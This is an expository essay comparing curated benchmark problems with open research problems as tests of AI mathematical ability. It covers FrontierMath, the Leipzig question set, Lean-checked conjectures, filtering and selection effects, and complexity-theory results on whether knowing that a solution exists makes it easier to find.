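# Curated hard problems and open problems as tests of AI

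## Curated problems, open problems and the cases between them

Researchers test what an AI system can do by giving it problems and counting how many it solves. They often use mathematics, because a mathematical answer is right or wrong and a computer can often check it. The problems come in two kinds. A *curated problem* is one whose author has a solution before any solver sees it. School exercises, contest questions and the items in most benchmarks (fixed sets of problems on which researchers compare systems) are curated problems. An *open problem* is a precisely stated problem that nobody is known to have solved. For years the well-known tests of AI in mathematics consisted almost entirely of curated problems, but in 2025 and 2026 AI systems began to solve open ones too, some of them famous. It now matters how much we can infer from results on one kind about the other, and from either about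 machines that do research on their own.

Whether a problem is open depends on what people know, so its status can change. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, dropped a group theory question during revision after its compilers found the answer already in the literature. It moved four more problems, including one on the irrationality of the number ζ(5), to a companion set of solved problems because solutions had appeared during 2026.

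### Open does not mean hard

The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of more than 1,200 questions left by Paul Erdős. AI systems have solved a fair number of the problems the list labelled "open". *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that many of these were obscure questions that mathematicians had forgotten until the list revived them, and that they were solved by straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Others, such as the unit distance conjecture, were famous in their field and had already led to many papers and partial results.

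Some collections focus on less famous problems. *OEIS Open* (2026) contains 492 conjectures about integer sequences, which a Google model picked from a larger pool for being non-trivial but not famous. They are open in the strict sense, but their difficulty is unknown because an obscure conjecture seldom has a record of failed attempts.

Curated problems can be very hard. The research group Epoch AI runs a benchmark called FrontierMath, whose 338 problems all have known answers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

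The fact that a problem is open is evidence of its difficulty only to the extent that capable people have tried and failed to solve it, and even then the evidence is imperfect. In his commentary for Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Bloom points out that mathematicians have often misjudged a problem's difficulty and learned of the mistake only when somebody found a short, elegant proof.

### What a curated problem gives its solver

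Whoever sits down to a curated problem receives five things along with the text.

- **A solution exists.** The solver has an existence guarantee, and never has to wonder whether the search is hopeless.
- **Known methods reach it.** The author got there with mathematics that already existed, and usually at a manageable length.
- **The statement is precise.** Somebody has worked the problem through, which tends to expose loose wording. Erdős's problem 978, about the values of polynomials, shows what can happen otherwise: people who tried to write it down formally found that it needed several extra conditions before it asked what it was meant to ask.
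- **The answer can be marked.** The author has a reference answer, and if that answer is a number, a program can make the comparison instantly.
- **Someone else chose the question.** Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, put creating and selecting questions at the head of their list of what mathematical research consists of, followed by building theories and only then by finding and proving answers.

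Unlike a curated problem, an open problem comes with no guarantee that a solution exists, no assurance that known methods are enough, and no reference answer. But a famous conjecture is still precisely stated, there may be other ways to check a solution, and someone else has already chosen it as worth solving.

### Five cases in between

The first case is a result that somebody has proved but not published. Abouzaid and colleagues took ten questions from their own research, each with a proof of roughly five pages or less, and kept the proofs encrypted until 13 February 2026. Under the definitions above, these are curated problems, but they resemble research more than a contest question does because they came up in real work and no solution was available to copy. Marking is laborious because a question can have several valid proofs, so an expert has to read each attempt. The *First Proof Second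 Batch* (2026) turned this informal experiment into a formal benchmark.

Solving some open problems means producing an object that is hard to find but easy to check. One such problem, open until August 2026, was to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose Galois group is M23. As a simpler example of a Galois group, the equation *x*² + 1 = 0 has two roots, *i* and −*i*. If they are swapped in any true equation that involves them and has rational coefficients, the equation stays true. The Galois group consists of this swap and the option of leaving both roots in place. A polynomial of degree 23 can have 23 different roots, and there are about 2.6 × 10²² ways to shuffle them. M23 is a particular collection of 10,200,960 shuffles, and the task was to write down a polynomial for which exactly those shuffles keep every such equation true.

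Known algorithms can find a polynomial's group, but nobody has a general method for finding a polynomial with a given group. M23 is one of the 26 "sporadic" groups, which fit into no family, and by the end of the 1980s it was the only one not known to have a polynomial. Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* presented the problem to AI systems in a single sentence and required each coefficient to have fewer than 100 digits. It included a warm-up about the related group M22, for which the answer is well known. Epoch estimated a 95 to 99% chance that the problem was solvable as stated. But Bjorn Poonen, one of the eventual solvers, recalled in Chiou's *Mathematicians use AI to find mysterious symmetries, solving decades-old problem* that some people had wondered whether any such polynomial existed.

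*The Mathieu group M23 is a Galois group over Q* (Huang, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) gives a polynomial with this Galois group that fits in a few lines, with no coefficient longer than fourteen digits. The six mathematicians used several AI models to search the literature, write code and rule out other approaches. Parts of their calculation were numerical and not rigorous, but this didn't matter because the algebra program Magma could certify the final polynomial. Their main computing method already existed, and it worked because one of seven candidate curves turned out to have a special symmetry, for which they have no conceptual explanation. Nobody could have assured a solver beforehand that known methods would be enough.

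Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so there is no object to test. A mathematician can instead state the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a mathematical proof. A Lean file contains definitions, a statement and a proof. A small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic and a short list of permitted axioms. Mathlib, a large shared library, supplies the definitions and theorems that mathematicians have already formalized. Where a proof is missing, the author writes "sorry" as a placeholder, which the solver must replace with a proof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) is a library of 7,559 statements written in Lean, including 1,642 open conjectures. One of these, which takes up only a few lines, is Robin Hartshorne's 1974 conjecture that every vector bundle of rank two on a projective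 space of dimension seven or more splits into simpler pieces.

Adamczewski and Bloom let a model prove either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a fair task. However, a statement can be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case neither proof exists.

The kernel certifies only that this exact statement follows from these axioms. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research* that whether the statement captures the intended problem, and whether the result is new or important, are separate matters. Maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* have so far repaired 291 statements that did not match their intended meaning. The same concern shaped the checking of the largest AI proof to date, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. The mathematician Levent Alpöge produced the proof with Anthropic's model Claude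 and released it on 20 November 2026. It runs to about 17 million lines of code. The communities that develop Lean and Mathlib confirmed it within a day. According to 澎湃科技's *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), they established that the statement was Mathlib's standard one, that the code compiled for dozens of researchers, that the theorem proved was identical to that statement, and that several independently written checkers accepted the reasoning.

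A problem can also be listed as open when somebody solved it long ago. Erdős's problem 1043 concerns the region where a polynomial with leading coefficient 1 has absolute value at most 1, and asks whether that region always has a projection of length at most 2 onto some straight line. Christian Pommerenke showed in 1961 that it does not, by giving a region whose every projection is longer than 2.386. His solution was a brief side comment between two theorems that relied on a paper he had written in German two years earlier, and the published review of his article did not mention it. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes how mathematicians using OpenAI's GPT-5 to search the literature found this solution and those of nine other problems listed as open. They write that "open" on that list meant roughly that at least one professional had searched the internet for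 a solution and failed to find it. A model that appears to solve such a problem may only have remembered or looked up the answer, a hazard that researchers call contamination.

Research tasks with no fixed statement are the furthest from contest questions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents had to decide which hypotheses to test and what evidence would settle them. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but the graders scored the two submissions 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

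The table sets these cases against the five properties.

| Case | A solution exists | Known methods reach it | Precise statement | Answer can be marked | Someone else chose the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary curated problem | Yes, and the solver knows it | Yes | Yes | Yes, against a reference answer | Yes |
| Proved but unpublished (First Proof) | Yes, and the solver knows it | Yes, in about five pages | Yes | Yes, by expert readers | Yes |
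| Checkable object (M23, before August 2026) | Probably | Nobody knew | Yes | Yes, by a program | Yes |
| Conjecture in Lean (Hartshorne) | A proof or a disproof, barring independence | Nobody knows | Yes, if the translation is faithful | Yes, by the kernel | Yes |
| On the list as open, but solved (problem 1043) | Yes, but the solver does not know it | Yes, since 1961 | Yes | Yes, by readers or from the old paper | Yes |
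| No fixed statement (two AI research questions) | Yes here, since the authors had a paper; in general unknown | Yes here; in general unknown | No | Only by expert judgement | In part: the question, but not the hypotheses |

The last column hardly varies. Even the agents that had to design their own studies started from a question that someone had considered worth months of work.

### How a model attempts a problem

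A language model by itself only produces text, so it works on research problems through a harness, a program that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes the setup for its benchmark of open problems, which gives models Python, a command line and web search. Epoch allows a million tokens (fragments of words) of output per attempt and makes four attempts at each problem. Adamczewski and Bloom gave their models a computer that had Lean, algebra software and copies of 476,000 mathematics papers, but no network connection. The models could also hand parts of the work to subagents. An attempt ended when the model settled the conjecture, spent $300 or used up 72 hours.

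The outcome of a single attempt is partly luck. When Adamczewski and Bloom ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repeatedly on the same conjectures, sometimes with larger budgets, it settled one of them in all six attempts, at costs from $47 to $271. It settled two others in only one attempt out of three. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *p* = 1/3, three attempts raise the chance from 33% to about 70%. An announcement that an AI has solved a problem is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts and their cost. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that developers frequently leave out both, along with the amount of human help.

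### From olympiad questions to open problems

AI systems went from solving curated problems to solving open ones in little more than two years. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, after people had translated the questions into formal language by hand. The next summer, as Skuse recounts in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of six in ordinary language and within the contest's time limits. In the spring of 2026 the best model answered half of FrontierMath's curated questions. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. On 19 July Alpöge presented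 a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Claude. On 1 August OpenAI presented new results on ten problems in mathematics and computer science, and the Riemann hypothesis was resolved in November.

People draw opposite lessons from such a record. Some think scores on curated problems are little evidence of research ability. Abouzaid and colleagues call contest questions an artificial domain that does not reflect how mathematicians work. Jiang and colleagues regard benchmark accuracy and open research claims as different achievements rather than successive levels on one scale. The rejected machine-learning papers fit this view well, because the kind of agent that produced them does well on research tasks with a fixed metric.

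The rival view is that curated and open problems differ in degree, and that the difference is shrinking. Bloom's account of AI's successes up to July 2026 gives this view some support. He thought AI had combined existing ideas in creative and unexpected ways to fill gaps between things mathematicians already knew. If many open problems can be solved by filling such gaps, they require much the same skill as very hard curated problems. Bloom left open whether AI could also invent new techniques. The Riemann proof may help answer that, but its written version is unpublished and more than 250,000 pages long, and mathematicians have barely begun to work out what ideas it contains.

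Much of the disagreement is about which of the five properties matter most. AI systems have already shown that they can solve problems without a guarantee that an answer exists or that known methods can reach it. The successes of 2026 are weaker evidence if the other three properties matter more: the precise statement, the markable answer and the choice of question. In each of the famous cases, people had posed the question long before, and a proof or a counterexample was enough to settle it.

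## How authors build hard problems with known answers

Anyone who writes a hard curated problem has to know the answer but make it hard to find. Some authors solve the problem first and trust that others will find it as difficult as they did. Others start with the answer, or the trick that produces it, and write a problem that hides it.

Multiplication is the simplest case. An author multiplies the primes 7,919 and 104,729 to get 829,348,951, which takes a couple of minutes on paper, then shows only the product and asks for its factors. The author already knows them, so writing the problem takes no skill at factoring. A solver who tries the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) reaches 7,919 on the thousandth attempt. With primes of 300 digits each, a computer still does the multiplication in a fraction of a second, but this search would take more than 10²⁹⁰ attempts. Much better methods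 exist, and nobody has proved that a fast one is impossible, so the difficulty of factoring is an assumption.

Research mathematicians can also build hard problems from structure that only a specialist would recognize. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 research-level questions with known answers. One question is how many orderings of the numbers 1 to 20 avoid two particular four-number patterns and have exactly 30 pairs out of order. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings of twenty numbers, too many to check one by one, so a solver has to find some regularity in the ones that qualify. An author who already knows that regularity has much less work to do.

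### Hard problems and hard solved problems

Someone who can produce hard problems can't necessarily produce them together with their solutions. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, made this distinction precise for NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows whether a computer can also find the solutions quickly, which is the question of whether P equals NP. Impagliazzo described five worlds we might be living in, depending on the answers to this and related questions. He illustrated them with a teacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Carl Friedrich Gauss in front of the class. Grouse needs a problem that Gauss can't solve and whose answer he can show the class afterwards.

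If P equals NP, Grouse can't stump Gauss, because Gauss can turn any method of checking solutions into a method of finding them. In a second world, Heuristica, hard problems exist but are hard to find. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss can't solve in a day, and a year to find one that Gauss can't solve in a month.

Impagliazzo considered Pessiland the worst of the five. There Grouse can easily produce problems that Gauss can't solve, but he can never produce the solutions along with them. Any procedure that generates problems with known solutions is a function *f* that turns random choices *x*, such as which two primes to multiply, into a problem *f*(*x*). In Pessiland every function that is easy to compute is also easy to invert, for almost all values of *x*. Gauss can therefore find some choices that lead to the problem, run Grouse's procedure on them and read off a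 solution. Grouse can still pose hard problems whose answers he doesn't know, but he can't solve them either.

Grouse needs a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. If such functions exist, he can pick *x*, compute *y* = *f*(*x*) and ask Gauss for any input that gives *y*, already knowing one himself. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so nobody has ruled out Pessiland.

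In these terms, an open problem is an unsolved instance that may be hard, and a hard curated problem is a hard solved instance. Hard solved instances are scarcer because the author must be able to hide something easily that the solver can recover only with great effort. The theory does not transfer neatly to benchmarks, because it concerns procedures that generate endless random problems, whereas a mathematician writes each question by hand. Even in computer science, the theory fits only loosely. *Rethinking Heuristica* (2024) points out that Impagliazzo's definitions do not account for a world in which computers solve many NP problems in practice while cryptography stays secure.

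### Limits on what an author can ask

An author who works forwards cannot set a problem harder than the ones they can solve. Working backwards from an answer loosens this limit, but the author still needs an answer to start from. Nobody could have set the Riemann hypothesis as a curated problem in 2025, because nobody had a proof. Even when an author builds a problem around a trick, the solver may not need it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro became the first model to solve one of the benchmark's hardest problems. It appeared to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

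Marking also limits what authors can ask. Organizers who want a program to mark thousands of attempts usually ask for a number or a formula, which a solver can find without a valid argument by using a heuristic, extending a pattern from small cases or guessing. Stump and colleagues therefore required an "unguessable" answer, meaning that a reader with several guesses and no detailed work should have no realistic chance of getting it right. They found this hard to achieve because several questions turned out to have only a handful of possible answers.

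Repeated attempts make lucky guesses more likely. If a question has ten plausible answers, a solver who picks at random has a 10% chance of being right on one attempt and an 88% chance of being right at least once in twenty. FrontierMath largely avoids this because its answers are typically large integers or complicated symbolic expressions, so random guessing scores about zero, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025).

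Asking for a proof prevents a model from guessing the answer, but a proof takes a lot of work to mark. *First Proof Second Batch* took this approach, asking mathematicians for unpublished problems that needed a nonstandard insight and had a proof of at most eight pages. Each contributor also registered in advance what was new in the argument, its general strategy and how difficult they expected the problem to be. Readers can compare a model's proof with these descriptions, though the difficulty estimate is still the contributor's own.

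### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is the best-known attempt to build a large set of very hard problems that a program can mark. It has four tiers. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones that would suit an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. In Epoch AI's setup, a model can reason at length and run Python code, with a limit of a million tokens for everything it reads and writes. If it reaches 660,000 tokens without an answer, it must submit one in its next message. The answer is a short Python function that must return the right value within 30 seconds. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, models may look things up because the problems are unpublished.

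Access to the FrontierMath problems has caused trouble since the start. OpenAI commissioned the original 300 problems and owns them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It received the statements and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch planned to withhold. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the arrangement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know that an AI company was paying for them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch later conceded that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open about the arrangement, particularly with those mathematicians.

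By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and to 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1 to 3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. There is no sign here that access to the solutions gave the model a large advantage, but OpenAI lacked the solutions to so few problems that a modest advantage could easily have gone undetected.

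Every model scored below 2% at the launch in November 2024, according to Digital Applied (2026). The most recent scores come from the table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which gives each model's best result across all effort settings (how long it was allowed to reason).

| When | Model | Problems | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | All models at launch | Version 1 | Under 2% | Digital Applied |
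| October 2025 | GPT-5 | Tiers 1–3, version 1 | 29% | Epoch AI |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4, version 1 | 13% | Epoch AI |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3, version 1 | 50% | Epoch AI |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4, version 1 | 38% | Epoch AI |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Tier 4, version 2 | 83.0% | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Tier 4, version 2 | 87.8% | OpenAI |
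| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Tier 4, version 2 | 97.6% | OpenAI |

The two versions in the table differ because many of the original problems had errors. Epoch AI at first estimated that 7% did. On 11 May 2026 it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After people checked the flags, it released version 2 on 12 June, with 135 of the 350 problems corrected and another 12 removed (42% in total). The new version has 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4, of which twelve are public.

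Of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, 128 turned out to need correction or removal, so some may have seemed out of reach for AI only because their reference answers were wrong. In October 2025, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 thirty-two times on the private problems in these tiers. One run solved 29%, and all 32 together solved 46% at least once. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, from 5.4 percentage points for the second run to 1.5 for the last sixteen. A hundred more attempts at each of ten unsolved problems solved none of them. Pooling every recorded run of every model raised the total to 57%, and Epoch estimated that even endless repetition would stop short of 70%. It allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, which seemed generous at the time, and concluded that about a fifth of the benchmark was probably out of reach for the models of the day.

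Tier 4 scores from before and after June are not comparable for the same reason. The correction affected 19 of the tier's original 50 problems. If all 19 faults had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a perfect solver would have scored only 62% on version 1. The repairs therefore probably account for some of the jump from 38% to 88% and above, although no solver could reach 98% without solving very hard problems.

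GPT-6 Astra's score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems in Tier 4. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 36, although Anthropic has no access to the share of problems and solutions that is exclusive to OpenAI. OpenAI describes the tier as saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to distinguish them. But Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved only 2 of 68 open problems.

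### A hundred questions from Leipzig

FrontierMath took years to go from nearly impossible for AI to saturated, while the collection by Stump and colleagues went most of the way in three weeks. Stump and colleagues were among the 49 mathematicians who compiled it between 1 April and 15 May 2026, mostly at a three-day workshop at the Max Planck Institute in Leipzig. Nobody was paid for the questions. The rules barred open problems, questions that were hard only because they needed a lot of computation, and solutions that relied on unpublished work. Many contributors found the last rule a nuisance because they wanted to ask about their current research. The typical question took existing research further than a paper would, for instance to an example too long to print.

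In mid-May five leading models and their predecessors each had one attempt at every question. GPT-5.5 did best with 44 correct answers, and none of the ten models solved 41 of the questions. Then the organizers had three of the models try each question 20 times. GPT-5.5 solved 75 at least once, and the number that no model had solved fell to 16. In early June two systems that reason for longer, GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Think, had three attempts at each question, after which only two questions remained unsolved. A rerun in September with newer models left one unsolved. The best of these models solved 91 with one attempt per question.

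These stages differ in more than the quality of the models. The organizers disabled web search and code execution in the first stage, then enabled them for nearly all the models in September. The tools made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 questions with a code interpreter, but only 68 without one and at a slightly lower effort setting. The questions had also been public since June, though without their answers, so later models may have benefited from contamination. More attempts could also outweigh model quality. No model solved four of the questions in September, but weaker models that had 20 attempts each had already solved two of those four in May.

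The models also helped correct the authors' mistakes. An AI review after the workshop flagged possible mathematical problems in 16 submissions, which led to 12 revised statements, most with minor changes, and the removal of three questions. During the longer runs, the authors corrected four more answers, and GPT-5.5 Pro had given the correct answer in three of those cases. Marking against a reference answer works well as long as the author is much more reliable than the solver. Once the two are about equally reliable, nobody can tell from a disagreement which of them is wrong, so someone has to redo the mathematics.

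Stump and colleagues concluded that exercise-style questions based on public research have reached their limits for the best models, although they still separate the weaker ones. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI had reached a similar view in early May. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, he argued in his newsletter that the next reasoning benchmarks will have to give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who are better than the models.

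### Filtering against models

Authors who can no longer predict which questions models will find hard can test their questions on models and keep those that some or all of the models get wrong. In Leipzig, a contributor could submit a question only if at most three of the five current models had answered it correctly. Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of expert-written questions from many subjects, accepted only questions that the leading models of the time had failed when tested.

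Filtering produces a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because the remaining problems were not picked at random. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and the organizers keep only the 500 or so it gets wrong. The model's score on these is 0%. But its chance on each question is still 50%, so on a second try it would get about 250 right, and its score would rise from 0% to about 50% even though the model had not changed.

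In this example all the failures were bad luck. At the other extreme, the model always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. The filter again leaves 500, but now the second try also scores 0%. GPT-5.5's twenty runs on the Leipzig questions fall between these extremes. It solved 27 questions in every run, 25 in none, and 48 in only some. A rough estimate from the published counts is that if somebody kept only the questions it got wrong in a single run, about 47 would remain, and it would solve about one in six of them on another run. So most of the difficulty that such a filter picks up is real, but the starting score of zero still makes the model look worse than it is.

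The size of the effect depends on the filtering rule. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, used filtering to build a test of easy questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They tried each candidate question four times on each of five models and kept it if any model made even one mistake. This rule is loose enough that if each model were right 95% of the time and the mistakes were independent, a question would still have about a 64% chance of being kept (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). The purpose was to find questions that models answer unreliably, and one mistake in twenty tries is some evidence of that.

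Kelly and colleagues turned each question into a family of four close variants and tested 18 models, 16 of which came out after data collection ended. Most of the models therefore avoid the crudest form of the selection effect, in which a model is tested on questions chosen because it got them wrong. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On average, they got all four variants right in all four tries for 86% of the families. If a model that is right 97% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get all 16 answers right for only about 61% of the families. The mistakes must therefore cluster in particular families, which are harder for the models than the rest.

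Filtering also collects faulty questions. When the reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, and the filter keeps the question as a hard one. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submissions have wrong reference answers, and a model correctly solves 80% of the other 950. Keeping its apparent failures leaves 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. With a better model that solved 95% of the sound questions, about half of the remaining set would be faulty. Kelly and colleagues had four people try each original question, and kept the 251 families in which at least three of them solved it. A further audit removed 115 of these families for reasons including ambiguous wording, variants that changed the task and wrong reference answers.

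## What it is worth to know that a solution exists

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that most scientific work addresses problems that researchers can assume have solutions. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he described this "normal science" as solving puzzles within a framework that researchers take for granted and that helps them choose such problems. He contrasted these puzzles with pressing problems such as a cure for cancer or a lasting peace, which may have no solution. Researchers doing normal science are in a position between that of a student taking an exam and that of a mathematician working on a famous conjecture, because they expect an answer that nobody has found yet.

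A solver with this kind of confidence may know that a solution exists, that it is short or within reach of known methods, and whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. A solver can know one of these things without the others. Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that he had a proof, too long to fit there, that *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Readers who believed him thought they knew all three things. Fermat was right about the answer, and a proof does exist, but the one that Andrew Wiles completed in 1994 relies on twentieth-century mathematics.

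Whoever sets a curated problem vouches that known methods can solve it. If the problem is worded "prove that", the solver also learns that the statement is true, whereas "is it true that" leaves this open.

### When to stop searching

Suppose a solver thinks there is a 70% chance that a problem has a solution, and runs a month-long search that has a 50% chance of finding a solution if there is one. The search fails. Beforehand, there was a 30% chance that no solution existed and a 35% chance (half of 70%) that one existed but the search would miss it. The probability that a solution exists is now 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.30), or about 54%. A solver who had a guarantee that a solution exists would still put it at 100%.

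The table continues the example, on the assumption that each search is as good as the last and independent of it.

| Failed searches so far | Chance that a solution exists | Chance that the next search succeeds | The same, with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 35% | 50% |
| 1 | 54% | 27% | 50% |
| 2 | 37% | 18% | 50% |
| 3 | 23% | 11% | 50% |
| 4 | 13% | 6% | 50% |

If a solution is worth the effort of five searches, another search is worthwhile only while its chance of success is above 20%. The solver without a guarantee that a solution exists should stop after two failures, but the solver with that guarantee should continue until it finds the solution.

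The last column is too optimistic, because anyone who has failed four times should start to doubt that the searches were as good as they seemed. But if a solution is guaranteed to exist, the failures must be due to the method, which is a reason to try a different one.

Knowing only that a solution exists would not give a solver reason to persist for long. A solver might be certain that a proof exists but only 70% sure that known methods can reach it, and have only those methods to search with. The calculation is then the same as for the solver without a guarantee, so both should stop at the same point. Persistence on a curated problem is justified mainly because the problem's author has already reached the answer with existing mathematics.

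The existence of a proof also puts no practical limit on its length. A solver who knew that a proof existed could in principle find it by generating every possible text, shortest first, and checking each one. But no program can calculate, for every statement, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof, if it has one. With such a program, we could decide whether any statement is provable by checking every text up to that limit, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this in general. The contributors to First Proof promised proofs of about five pages, so they gave solvers much more information than the fact that a proof existed.

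Problem authors can also be wrong. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics. For one of its tests, the team looked for contest questions that four leading models had failed on every attempt. At a late stage they had 24, and closer checking showed that half had a flaw that kept the best models from solving them. We would expect this from the arithmetic. If a solver assumes a 10% chance that a curated problem is faulty, four failed searches of the kind in the table reduce the chance that it is sound from 90% to 36%.

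### Guarantees in complexity theory

So far, the guarantee that a solution exists has mattered only for deciding whether to keep searching. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, can address whether the guarantee also makes a solution easier to find.

Sometimes a theorem guarantees that a solution exists. For example, any ten different two-digit numbers include two different groups with the same sum. The ten numbers form 1,023 groups, counting single numbers as groups, and no group adds up to more than 945, so at least two groups must share a sum. The proof doesn't identify them. A computer can easily try all 1,023 groups, but the theorem also covers a hundred different 28-digit numbers, which form more than 10³⁰ groups, too many to try them all.

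Search problems of this kind make up a class called TFNP, short for "total function NP". Every instance has a solution, and a computer can check a proposed one quickly. Factoring belongs to the class too, because every whole number above 1 has prime factors.

Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou, who introduced the class around 1990, showed that its problems are probably not among the hardest in NP. The usual example of a hardest problem is satisfiability, the task of assigning true or false to each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. Satisfiability is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

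Suppose some TFNP problem were NP-hard. We could then translate any formula into an instance of that problem and learn from the instance's solution whether the formula was satisfiable. The instance would have a solution even when the formula was unsatisfiable, and that solution would be a short, easily checked proof that no assignment works. NP would then equal coNP, the class of problems in which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is "no". Most complexity theorists think the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

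A theorem that every instance of a problem has a solution therefore seems to limit how hard the problem can be. But for a curated problem, the solver has only the author's word that a solution exists, since the problem does not belong to a family whose members all have solutions.

In the worst case, knowing that a solution exists makes the search no easier. Suppose a program can find a satisfying assignment within a known time limit whenever a formula has one. We can run it on any formula and check its output. If it hasn't produced a valid assignment by the time limit, none exists. A fast method for formulas known to have a satisfying assignment is therefore also a fast method for all formulas.

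Also knowing that the solution is unique doesn't help much. In 1986 Valiant and Vazirani, in *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions*, showed how to thin out a formula's solutions at random by adding conditions such as "an even number of these variables are true", each of which eliminates about half of the remaining solutions. If the original formula has any solutions, there is at least a one-in-four chance that exactly one is left at some stage. A fast method for formulas with a single solution could then find it, and repeating the procedure would make a miss unlikely. Oliveira (2022), in *Lecture 14*, states the version closest to a curated problem with one right answer. In this version, a fast method for formulas with exactly one solution would imply that NP = RP, which means that fast programs that make random choices could solve every problem in NP with only a small chance of missing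 a solution.

These results are about the hardest instances. *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (Pass and Venkitasubramaniam, 2019) instead considers problems drawn at random by a challenger who wants to defeat the solver. It shows that if some NP problems are hard on average, then some remain hard on average even when the challenger may draw only solvable ones. The challenger can guarantee a solution by drawing it together with the problem, which yields hard problems only if one-way functions exist, or by drawing from TFNP, where every problem has a solution. Under the same assumption about NP, at least one of these methods must yield hard problems. So even in Pessiland, where Impagliazzo's Professor Grouse can't produce hard problems together with their solutions, he can still give Gauss a hard problem and truthfully promise that it has a solution.

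The theorems undermine the idea that curated problems must be easier simply because somebody knows they have solutions. They don't measure how much that knowledge helps in research, because they concern fast methods for infinite families of problems, whereas a mathematician has a single problem and must decide whether to work on it for another month.

### Questions with no right answer

If models have learned to expect a solution, they should do badly on questions that have none. *BrokenMath* (2025) tested this by using a language model to turn competition theorems into false but plausible statements. After an expert reviewed the statements, it presented them to models as ordinary requests for a proof. *Soohak* (2026) includes 99 problems that are invalid as written, and even strong commercial models often tried to answer them.

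MathArena's version, BrokenArXiv, became much more like research in August 2026. Until then, its organizers had altered true statements from the abstracts of recent papers. They now use claims that a recent paper has refuted, many of them conjectures that mathematicians had taken seriously. They ask each model to try to prove the false claim, and the model can run code but cannot go online.

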